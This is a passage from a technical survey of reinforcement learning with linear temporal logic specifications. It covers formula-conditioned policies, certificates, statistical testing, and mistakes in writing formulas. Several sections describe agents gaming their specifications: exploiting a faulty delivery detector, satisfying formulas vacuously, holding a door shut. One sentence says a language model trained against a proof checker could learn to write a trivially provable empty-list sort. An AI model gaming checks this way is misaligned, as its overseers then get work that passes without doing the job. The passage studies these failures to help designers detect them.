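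Gao and colleagues instead store states in which the agent has incurred a cost and add an artificial cost to states that resemble them. They report significantly fewer violations at similar reward. The method needs examples of danger, so it can't steer a courier away from the stairs if the courier has never fallen.

Such violations have persisted in tests of constrained learning. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or push objects while limiting their contact with hazards. CPO, which Achiam had helped to develop, failed to stay fully within the budget in nearly all of these tasks, which the researchers attributed to approximation errors. Simpler primal-dual methods did better. In 2025 Gao and colleagues still described significant violations during training as common to both families of methods. A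 designer should therefore measure the cost of a finished policy over fresh episodes rather than rely on the network's own estimate.

### Networks that take a formula as input

Each agent described so far learns one task. A network can also take the formula as an input, which lets a designer specify a new task after training and have the robot attempt it immediately.

LTL2Action, by Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues (2021), feeds the network the formula's syntax tree and simplifies the formula as the agent satisfies parts of it. The network has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean, and the method can't handle tasks that go on forever. DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate (2025), translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and gives the network a path through it. The path lists, for each step, the sets of propositions that would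 advance the task.

Such lists get long when many propositions can be true at once. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replace them with short Boolean formulas. With propositions a, b, c and d, for example, "a and not c" stands for the four sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. Their method, StructLTL, handles a new task as follows:

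1. It builds the automaton and searches it for paths that lead to a cycle with an accepting state.
2. It describes each step of a path by two Boolean formulas, one to make true and one to avoid. For a courier that must fetch a parcel and deliver it without falling, the path is "reach p, avoid x", then "reach w, avoid x".
3. A second network, trained together with the policy, estimates the agent's chance of completing each path from its current position, and the method picks the best one.
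4. The policy network receives the whole path and chooses actions until the automaton changes state. The method then repeats the search from the new state.

The agent trains on random paths of at most two steps and never receives a complete LTL formula during training. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the path and −1 for making a forbidden formula true.

### Formulas unlike those in training

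Jackermeier and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, one where a robot moves between coloured zones and one where it carries crates and vases between regions of a warehouse. They compared StructLTL with LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, which comes from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) and gives the network only the next step. They trained every method with 10 random seeds and ran 512 test episodes per seed. The table shows success rates averaged over the tasks in each group. All these tasks can be finished in a limited time.

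| Method | Zones, 8 tasks | Warehouse, 10 tasks | Warehouse, 6 tasks with unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.49 | 0.41 | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GenZ-LTL (simplified version in the warehouse) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| StructLTL | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For the last column, the agents trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then were tested on conditions that joined three, such as being in region A with both a crate and a vase. DeepLTL's success rate fell to between 0.04 and 0.12 on half of these tasks. StructLTL's success rate stayed above 0.88 on all but one, where it was 0.77.

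Three of the zone tasks tested whether the agents planned ahead. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear, so going to the nearest purple zone may make the rest of the task impossible. GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 49% to 65% of these episodes because it plans for one step of the task at a time, like the options in the section on reward machines. StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94%.

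Longer formulas are also harder. Jackermeier and colleagues trained on sequences of at most two goals and tested on sequences of up to 12. They report that StructLTL kept a high success rate and did better than the other methods. Some decline is unavoidable, since a robot that completes each step with probability 0.98 completes 12 in a row only 78% of the time. *One Subgoal at a Time* reports that the success rate of one competing method fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when the formulas became more complex.

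These results support the claim that a network can generalise to new formulas, within limits. StructLTL's developers trained the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The test formulas also use only propositions from training. A robot that has never learned what "red zone" means can't follow a formula that mentions one.

The evidence is weaker for tasks without an end. For these tasks, the researchers counted how often the agent completed an accepting cycle within 1,000 steps, and StructLTL had the highest count on most of them. But a higher count doesn't imply a higher satisfaction probability, as the courier's short route shows.

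An automaton's state also omits some of what the agent has done. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) presents software that marks every part of a formula as true, false or still open at each time step. For "eventually get key A, and eventually get key B", it marks the first half as true once the agent has key A, while the second half and the whole formula stay open. The record therefore distinguishes agents that collect the keys in different orders. Brindise and colleagues suggest using such records to reward an agent for finding new ways to do a task, but leave thorough experiments to later work.

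### Smoothing the automaton

Rewards from a formula are often so rare that a network has nothing to learn from. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, illustrate this with a car travelling at 10 metres per second that must brake to a stop in a parking area without entering the grass beyond it. If the car brakes at a constant rate, the probability of satisfying the formula is 1 for decelerations between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared and 0 for all others, so a small change in braking usually leaves it unchanged.

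Their remedy is a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action affects later states. To carry this information through to the reward, they also have to smooth the automaton. If a proposition means $g(s)>0$ for some measured quantity $g$, they treat it as true with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s)}}$$

The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability, and the reward changes gradually with the agent's actions. The reward follows the scheme with two discount factors.

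The researchers trained policies for four simulated systems, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot with 37 state variables, using one fixed formula for each system and five random seeds. On the cart, methods that used the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Two standard algorithms that didn't use those gradients did worse. One earned no meaningful reward with any seed after 100 million steps, and the other failed with one seed. When the gradient methods were given the original, unsmoothed reward, their performance dropped sharply in all four systems, so the improvement came largely from the smoothing.

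The smoothed reward can differ from the real one by an amount that depends on the units. A courier half a metre beyond its safety margin satisfies "far enough from the stairs" with probability 0.62 if $g$ is in metres, and almost 1 if it is in centimetres. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in returns, but they count only cases in which every proposition is wrong at once. A single wrong proposition can be enough to cause a false transition, so the bound is doubtful for formulas with several propositions. They also report returns as proxies for satisfaction probabilities. A designer who uses the method should run the finished policy with the ordinary automaton and count how often it satisfies the formula.

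### Checking a policy on a finite model

Checking a fixed policy is easier than learning an optimal one because it doesn't require comparing the policy with others. If the model is known and has finitely many states, a neural-network policy is no harder to check than one stored in a table. The designer computes the network's action in every product state, and a model checker then checks the resulting Markov chain against the specification as before.

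With continuous states, the designer can divide the state space into cells and build a finite model of how the policy moves the system between them. Results for the finite model are only approximately right for the original system. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next cell are wrong by at most $\eta$ in total at every step. One can run the model and the original side by side so that they agree on each next cell with probability at least $1-\eta$. They agree for all of the first $H$ steps with probability at least $1-H\eta$, so the probability of any event within $H$ steps differs by at most $H\eta$. To estimate the probability of "no fall in the first 10,000 steps" to within 0.01, this bound requires $\eta$ to be at most one in a million. The bound gives no useful guarantee for "never fall", because $H$ is infinite.

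In 2020 Edoardo Bacci and David Parker built such a model by computing, for whole regions of states, where the network and the noise could take the system. They derived bounds on the probability of safe operation over a fixed number of steps that hold for every starting state in a region. In 2022 Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez trained a neural network to group the states and estimated the model's error from sampled transitions. Their method scales better but gives a weaker guarantee. The guarantee holds with high probability over the samples, and the error is an average over the states the policy tends to visit, so the error may be much larger at a rarely visited state near the stairs.

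The number of cells limits the first approach. With 100 cells per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. The four-legged robot, with 37 variables, would have far too many cells for this approach.

### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

A certificate can replace the finite model. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and one can check it one step at a time without computing any long-run probabilities. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for requirements of the form "reach the goal with probability at least $\rho$, and avoid the unsafe states until then". (A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next.) The function $V$ is never negative and has to meet three conditions:

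- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

A run can reach an unsafe state only if $V$ climbs from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$. Because $V$ falls on average, the probability of this is at most $1-\rho$. A run that never reaches an unsafe state must reach the goal, because $V$ can't fall forever.

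For a courier that takes the short route and has to make one delivery without falling, we can set $V$ to 1 at the depot and 0 at the customer. To prove a success probability of 0.98, we need $V=50$ in the stairwell. The expected value after one step is then $0.01\times50=0.5$, which is less than 1, so the certificate is valid. To prove 0.99, the true success probability, we would need $V=100$. The expected value would then be exactly 1, so the third condition would fail. We can prove any bound below 0.99 this way.

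For a neural policy, the certificate is usually a second neural network. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, find it in a loop:

1. They start from a policy trained with any standard algorithm.
2. A learner trains a network to meet the three conditions, and may adjust the policy as well.
3. A verifier divides the state space into cells and checks a stricter version of the conditions in each. The extra strictness covers the other points in the cell. It depends on the cell's size and on the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the environment.
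4. If a cell fails, the verifier divides it further where that could help, or passes it to the learner as a counterexample. If every cell passes, the proof is complete.

Proving a high success probability requires a steep certificate. If a starting state and an unsafe state are one unit apart and $\rho$ is 0.999999, $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million over that distance, so the verifier needs extremely small cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they report proofs for probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

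The result is a proof that holds for every starting state and doesn't depend on samples or on how training went. The proof covers only the final policy, because the loop may change the policy along the way. It also assumes the designer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. Since the verifier works with cells, the amount of computation again rises steeply with the number of state variables.

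### Certificates for recurring tasks

A certificate can also prove that something will keep happening forever. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first certificates that work for every ω-regular requirement. It uses an automaton with pairs of sets of states $(A,B)$, which accepts a run if, for each pair, the run visits $B$ infinitely often whenever it visits $A$ infinitely often. The certificate's value must fall on average in states in $A$ but not $B$, must not rise on average in states in neither set, and may rise in $B$.

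For "keep delivering", $A$ contains all states and $B$ contains the customer. On the courier's long route, the number of steps to the next delivery is a valid certificate. It is 2 at the depot, 1 in the corridor and 0 at the customer, so it decreases by 1 at every step until the robot delivers. The certificate has to cover only the states that the policy can reach. The stairwell isn't among them, so this also proves that the robot never falls. On the short route, the robot can reach the stairwell, where it stays. The certificate would have to keep decreasing there, but no function of the state can decrease while the state stays the same, so the proof correctly fails.

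This certificate can only prove that a specification holds with probability 1. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to lower probabilities by combining two functions. One bounds the probability that the run ever leaves a safe region, and the other shows that inside this region the run keeps returning to accepting states.

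Henzinger and colleagues tested their software on small examples. In one, a point starts between 2 and 3 on a line and drifts to the left on average, but gets stuck forever if it passes 100. The software proved that the point satisfies requirements such as "keep returning to the negative side" with probability at least 0.9999. It took between 0.35 and 172 seconds on each of the eleven problems. The software needs both the environment and the policy as polynomials, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. The researchers also admit that even the best constraint solvers struggled. If the search fails, the policy may still be correct, because some correct policies have no certificate of this kind.

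Reinforcement learning might supply the certificate itself. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the value function $V$ of a policy that satisfies a formula with probability 1 gives the certificate $1/(1-\gamma)-V$. Here $V$ is the expected discounted reward. The proof assumes that the average time to the next reward is bounded.

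With a reward of 1 per delivery and $\gamma=0.9$, the courier's certificate on the long route is 7.01 at the depot, 6.68 in the corridor and 6.31 at the customer. It falls by at least 0.33 at each step towards a delivery, so a network that estimates each value to within 0.16 would produce a valid certificate. But if the customer were 100 steps away, the certificate would fall by only about 0.000003 on the first step, which a network could hardly reproduce. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would increase the drop to about 0.006, but would also bring the instability described above.

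Abate and colleagues tested the theorem on a small grid world with formulas from all the main classes. They confirmed the results with the model checker PRISM. They computed the value functions exactly, so the experiments don't establish that values learned by a network are accurate enough. But a wrong estimate wouldn't produce a false proof, because the conditions must still pass a separate check.

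A certificate can confirm that a policy satisfies "keep delivering forever", which a finite log cannot do, because the certificate is based on a model in which the designer has stated which transitions are impossible.

### Testing a policy

A designer can test a policy without a model by fixing the policy, running it many times and counting the failures. This works for a network and an environment of any size, as long as each run ends and its log contains enough information to tell whether the run met the requirement.

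If a policy completes 3,000 independent missions without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.1% of missions, by the same calculation as for the courier's 3,000 safe trips.

A policy at that bound, failing on 0.1% of missions, has a 63% chance ($1-0.999^{1000}$) of failing at least once in the next 1,000. The test can't rule out a risk this high. To limit that risk to 1% with the same confidence, the designer would need about 298,000 missions without a failure.

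If some failures are acceptable, she may want to estimate the satisfaction probability instead. About 18,500 missions are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

The calculation holds only if she chose the policy before the test. If she tests 20 policies for 3,000 missions each and keeps one that never failed, she may have picked a lucky one. To keep the same overall confidence, each policy needs about 6,000 missions without a failure. If a policy fails and she retrains it, the count restarts from zero.

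The designer also has to run the missions on the policy that will be used in the building. Jackermeier and colleagues average their success rates over ten trained policies, which is the right way to judge a training method. On one warehouse task the average was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.94 across seeds. A designer who trains a single policy with this method could get one with a success rate well below the average.

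### The environment behind the check

All these checks apply to a particular environment. A test covers the conditions under which the missions ran, and a model check or certificate covers the model. Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of the courier robot's real missions, and the robot always falls on a wet floor. If the designer tested only on dry days, she could run a million missions without a failure even though the true failure rate was 1%. A certificate would not reveal the problem either if its equations described only a dry floor.

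Independence can fail in the same way. Three thousand missions run on one day share the same light, battery and camera settings, so they may provide little more evidence about other days than a few missions would. A designer can reduce this risk by drawing test missions at random from the conditions she expects in use, and by testing rare, dangerous conditions separately. For example, if she tests another 3,000 missions on wet floors, she gets a separate bound for wet floors.

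The courier robot can also invalidate a check by continuing to update its network after deployment, because the policy it then runs is no longer the one that passed. If the building's owner later replaces part of the corridor with a ramp, the designer needs a new model or new test missions before the robot goes back to work.

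## Finding errors in the specification

The checks in the last section compare a policy with a formula, so a policy can pass all of them and still do the wrong job if the formula is wrong. For example, a designer who writes ¬x when she means G ¬x could get a valid proof for a courier that falls down the stairs, because ¬x applies only to the first time step.

Supporters of formal specification hope that formulas are easier to get right than rewards. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) made an early version of this argument for robots. It computed the reward from a formula's robustness score to avoid rewards that a robot can exploit. In both of its comparisons, learning with this reward was faster and produced better policies than learning with hand-made rewards. This is evidence that a good formula can produce a good training signal, but it doesn't show whether designers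 can write good formulas.

A formula makes the designer's job easier only if it has one meaning, it is the formula she meant to write, its propositions match what happens in the world, and it covers everything she cares about.

### One formula, one meaning

LTL defines exactly which traces satisfy a formula, but English is less exact. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to write formulas about a panel of coloured lights. They intended "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which allows the light to be on already. Some participants instead wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which is also a fair reading of the sentence but requires the light to start off.

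Software can also check whether two formulas are equivalent. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses a program called Spot for this. Spot would show, for example, that G ¬x and ¬F x have the same meaning, although they are written differently.

However, the designer and her software must use the same definition. On infinite traces, "not next $a$" is equivalent to "next not $a$". At the last step of a finite trace there is no next step, so "not next $a$" is true and "next not $a$" is false. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people through a symposium on finite-trace logics. When asked whether equivalences like this one hold on finite traces, they answered incorrectly 21% of the time.

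A designer may also misread an operator and have in mind a different meaning from the one the formula has. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two readings of "x until y". In LTL, x may stay true after y happens, but some people assume that x must then become false. In the 2022 study, half of one group of 57 students instead overlooked that y has to happen at all.

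### Writing the formula one means

Greenman and colleagues gave participants three tasks: describing a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and judging whether a trace satisfies a formula. The participants were students on an applied logic course and researchers with some experience of LTL. The follow-up study used similar questions with other groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the two translation tasks.

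| Study | Participants | Wrong descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| First | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First | 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up | 22 students taught both logics | 16% | 21% |
| Follow-up | 18 students taught both logics, a year later | 16% | 25% |
| Follow-up | 24 people reached through the symposium | 20% | 34% |
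| Follow-up | 31 engineering students who had only read a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up | 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

Every group found it harder to write formulas than to describe them. The most common mistake in the first study was to leave out an "always", for example by writing ¬x instead of G ¬x. Others added an "always" where it didn't belong, as in (G red) U ¬red. Under the standard definition of U, this formula holds if the light is off at the first step and can never hold if the light starts on, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

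These rates may overstate how often a careful designer goes wrong. The first study used questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round, and the researchers told students to check only the syntax of their formulas, not the meaning. But the sentences were short and concerned only three lights. Real requirements tend to be longer, so designers may make more mistakes with them.

A designer might notice a mistake in a specification by rereading the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can do this. They showed a grid-world game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic to 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, deciding whether all plans that met the specification would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

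On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

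The task was new to all the participants, and mistakes had little consequence for them, so Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figure applies to professional reviewers. But they also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none included a test of that claim on anyone but its authors. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method.

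People also make mistakes when they write rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, describes the task exactly.

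In a study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the experts chose rewards whose optimal policy differed significantly from what the task required. For example, if an agent earns at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being neither hungry nor thirsty, its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The study found that experts tend to score each situation by how good it is, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. In addition, 68% chose rewards that suited their own learning algorithm or its settings but worked less well with others.

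Published reward functions have similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to earlier work on self-driving cars and found flaws in almost all of it.

None of these studies gave the same people the same task in both forms, so they can't establish whether formulas or rewards are easier to get right. The experts' 53% and the researchers' 28% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of answers. If a researcher had an independent 28% chance of getting each formula wrong, she would make at least one mistake in 63% of tasks that need three formulas. A fair test would ask half the designers to write a reward and the other half to write a formula, then compute the best policy for each reward and formula in a known MDP.

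A designer can also have a language model translate her English into a formula. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that two earlier tools reproduced the reference formula exactly about 90% of the time on three academic benchmarks. The sentences in these benchmarks are short and regular, with placeholders for the propositions. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the requirements have more nested structure, and the model has to use propositions from a given context. GPT-4o wrote a formula with the right meaning in only 8.3% of cases, or 14.7% when given five examples. Most often, it wrote a valid formula with propositions that were wrong or didn't exist. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are poor evidence about current models.

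*LTLGuard* (2026) improves translations with software that restricts small language models to grammatical formulas and shows them similar, already translated examples. This raised the share of correct translations from 31.4% to 67.1% for one model with 12 billion parameters. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that existing translators rely on input in which the phrases that stand for propositions are already marked correctly. Researchers can use its datasets to test the marking of these phrases separately, though all the sentences come from 43 templates.

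A designer with a new task has to judge the result herself, as she does when a language model writes a reward machine. The participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were bad at making similar judgments.

### When a detector is wrong

A correct formula can still accept the wrong behavior if the recorded values of its propositions don't match the world. Suppose the courier's delivery detector falsely reports a delivery with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of everything else. A robot that parks in the depot forever will record a false delivery about once every 1,000 steps. Its recorded trace satisfies GF w ∧ G ¬x with probability 1, although the robot delivers nothing.

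Any error rate above 0 has the same effect, because GF w sets no limit on the time between deliveries. An average reward is less sensitive to this kind of error. With a reward of 1 per reported delivery, the parked robot would average 0.001 per step, while a robot on the long route would average more than 0.33.

False alarms about falls have the opposite effect. If the fall detector gives a false alarm with probability 0.001 per step, it wrongly fails $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, of the 100-step runs in which the robot never falls. Over 10,000 steps, only about one safe run in 22,000 passes. Over an infinite run, a false alarm is certain, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 and the agent has no reason to avoid the stairs.

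The designer could install a second fall detector and count a fall only when both report one. If their errors are independent, this reduces the share of 100-step runs spoiled by a false alarm to 0.01%, though a false alarm is still certain over an infinite run. Two cameras of the same type may well make mistakes at the same time, and then the second adds little.

Errors that depend on location are worse, because an agent can learn to seek them out. Suppose the detector mistakes a poster in the corridor for the customer's door. A robot that stands in front of the poster records a delivery at every step. It satisfies the formula, and with a reward per delivery it earns three times as much as a robot that makes real deliveries.

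According to *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), most research on learning from temporal specifications assumes that the agent observes the propositions perfectly. *DeepDFA* lists several exceptions, including a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues. These address how to use a detector that is sometimes wrong or that outputs probabilities.

Probabilities matter most for rare events. If "delivered" is true on 1% of steps and the detector is right 95% of the time whether it is true or false, only 16% of its positive reports are correct ($0.0095/0.059$). An agent that treats every positive report as true will therefore usually be wrong when it concludes that it has made a delivery.

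In Umili and colleagues' method, the agent knows the automaton but has to learn which images mean "delivered" or "fallen". A neural network estimates the probability of each proposition, and these estimates give a probability for each of the automaton's states, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' smoothed automaton. If the courier's automaton is in "ok" and the network estimates the probability of a fall at 0.2, the automaton stays in "ok" with probability 0.8 and moves to "trap" with probability 0.2. Training adjusts the network until the automaton's predictions match the rewards that the agent receives.

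This works only if the rewards contain enough information. If the task is to visit two places in either order, the agent can't learn from the rewards which place has which name. The method also assumes that the formula and the rewards are correct.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, deal with the case in which the agent also has to learn the reward machine. Methods that assume perfect labels learn the wrong machine when the detector makes mistakes. Their method, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

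1. It converts the detector's reports into probabilities that each event really happened.
2. A solver looks for a small machine that explains the recorded runs. It may leave a run unexplained in return for a penalty, and it gives priority to runs with little uncertainty.
3. The agent learns a policy with this machine. When a run probably contradicts the machine, the solver looks for a new one.

In tests at several noise levels, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as their memory. In this setting, the agent also finds out reliably at the end of each run whether it reached the goal. A courier that has to rely on a faulty delivery detector wouldn't have this reliable feedback.

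In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove the separate labelling function. They object that someone has to write one for each environment and task, and that most standard environments don't come with one. Each transition in their machines instead has a condition on the raw state, such as "the robot's $x$-coordinate is above 4 and its $y$-coordinate is below 2". Q-learning with such a machine converges under the usual conditions, and in their experiments the results matched those of ordinary reward machines.

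The designer can then read each condition, as with the first-order formulas of Olivieri and colleagues, but still has to trust the measurements in it. If the state is a camera image, nobody could write "delivered" as a short condition on pixels.

### Satisfying the formula without doing the job

Suppose the designer of the courier robot writes G (p → F w), meaning that whenever the robot is at the parcel shelf, it later reaches the customer. A robot that never goes to the shelf satisfies this formula with probability 1. Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction, because the requirement to reach the customer never applies.

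An agent may even prefer the vacuous policy. If every route to the customer carried some risk of a fall, a robot that picked up parcels would sometimes violate the formula, so the best policy would be to stay in the depot and never violate it. Adding GF p, which requires the robot to keep visiting the shelf, rules out this policy.

The formula may also omit things the designer would want to forbid. Suppose the robot could reach the customer in one step by driving through a flower bed, without danger to itself. Both this route and the corridor satisfy GF w ∧ G ¬x with probability 1. With a reward of 1 per delivery and $\gamma=0.99$, the route through the flower bed has a return of 49.7 and the corridor has a return of 33.0, so the agent will choose the flower bed.

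An omission is also why the video-game character of Roy, Girgis and colleagues at first met all its limits but failed at its task.

The same problem can arise when a program writes code and a proof checker checks it against a formal specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list is provably correct. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A language model trained to pass the checker could learn to write the empty-list version because it is much easier to prove correct.

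Assumptions about the environment create another loophole. The courier can't deliver if the corridor door stays shut, so the designer might write

$$\mathsf{GF}\,\text{open}\;\rightarrow\;\mathsf{GF}\,w$$

which requires endless deliveries only if the door keeps opening. If the robot can park against the door and hold it shut, it satisfies the formula without delivering anything. The designer should therefore make assumptions only about things the robot can't influence. Even then the assumption may simply be false. If the door is permanently locked, every policy satisfies the formula, and a model checker will report a satisfaction probability of 1 for a robot that does nothing.

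### Testing a formula before training

The simplest test is to write down some traces, decide which are acceptable, and check that the formula holds on exactly those. For example, a designer might mean G ¬x ∧ GF w but write ¬x ∧ GF w, leaving out the first "always".

| Trace | Designer's verdict | ¬x ∧ GF w | G ¬x ∧ GF w |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliveries forever, no fall | acceptable | satisfied | satisfied |
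| one delivery, then nothing | unacceptable | violated | violated |
| one delivery, then a fall, then nothing | unacceptable | violated | violated |
| a fall, a rescue, then deliveries forever | unacceptable | satisfied | violated |

Only the last trace exposes the mistake. The courier MDP can't produce that trace because nobody rescues the robot, so a designer who tested the formula only on runs from this MDP would miss the mistake.

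Thinking of the right trace is the hard part, and software can help. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, generate the traces automatically. Their program learns a formula of LTL on finite traces from a person who only has to judge whether a given trace is acceptable:

1. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the verdicts so far, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis.
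2. It picks a rival formula from the list and looks for a trace that satisfies one of the two but not the other. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it discards the rival.
3. It asks the person about this trace and removes every formula that disagrees with her verdict. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
4. It stops when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

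In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the program's hypothesis allowed two pickups in a row. The program submitted the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} for a verdict, and the rejection of this trace ruled out the hypothesis. The program found the right formula after 16 verdicts and one hint in English, or after 20 verdicts without the hint.

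Roy and Huang prove that the method finds a formula equivalent to the intended one if that formula is within the size limit and the program compares all competing formulas. On 36 test formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, the method needed an average of 6.2 verdicts beyond an initial ten. Using only traces that a given environment could produce reduced that average to 2.5. But the resulting formula is then guaranteed to be right only for that environment, so it could contain the same kind of mistake as the missing "always" in the table.

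These experiments simulated the person with a program that never made mistakes. A single wrong verdict permanently removes the intended formula from the list. In Greenman and colleagues' follow-up, students who had studied both logics misjudged 2% to 3% of traces, and people reached through the symposium misjudged 8%. At an error rate of 2.8%, someone would get all 16 verdicts right only 64% of the time, and at 8.3% only 25% of the time. Designers may make fewer errors, because judging whether a delivery run is acceptable doesn't require interpreting a formula.

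The method also can't find a missing proposition. If the designer hasn't defined "in the flower bed", no trace will mention the flowers.

A vacuity check finds clauses that have no effect. The designer replaces part of the formula with "false" and checks the policy again. Replacing F w in G (p → F w) gives G ¬p, "never visit the shelf". If the policy also satisfies this stricter formula, the robot never visits the shelf, and the requirement to deliver did not affect the result. For a courier that delivers parcels, the satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. The designer should also check that some trace satisfies the formula and some trace violates it, because a formula that is always true or always false can't guide an agent.

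She can also pick something she cares about that isn't in the formula, such as the number of deliveries per day, and search for the policy that makes it as bad as possible while still satisfying the formula. For GF w ∧ G ¬x, a robot that is free to wait can deliver less and less often, so the search would show that the formula needs a deadline. If she searched for policies that damage as much of the building as possible, she would find the flower bed, provided her model includes it. The lexicographic methods described earlier can run such a search, with the formula as the first objective and the damage as the second.

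Designers can test rewards in a similar way. Booth and colleagues describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan that looks for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

### Why formulas are still easier to test

Defenders of formal specification can accept these findings and still argue that a mistake is easier to catch in a formula than in a reward. A designer can test a formula on a trace in a fraction of a second, before training anything. The result is yes or no, and it doesn't depend on a discount factor or a learning algorithm. To find out what a reward encourages, she has to compute or train a policy, and a bad result may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. Booth and colleagues found that most experts fitted their rewards to their own algorithm, which shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the two.

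The experiments support this reply for testing but not for reading. People misread formulas and tend to approve them, so a colleague's approval of a specification is weak evidence that it is right. Siu and colleagues recommend further research on showing reviewers example runs alongside the specification, and on asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. Greenman and colleagues suggest that participants might have avoided some mistakes if they had also been asked to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

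Formulas lose some of this advantage when a learning method turns them into rewards, so a designer who has tested a formula still has to test the trained policy against it.

When many projects reuse a specification, they can share the work of testing it. A company with courier robots in fifty buildings can write one formula and a list of a hundred traces with agreed verdicts, then recheck the formula against the list whenever someone changes it. After an accident, the company can add its trace to the list. The detectors need separate tests in each building, with real deliveries and real falls, because a formula that passes all hundred traces will still accept a robot that sets off a detector by standing in front of a poster.
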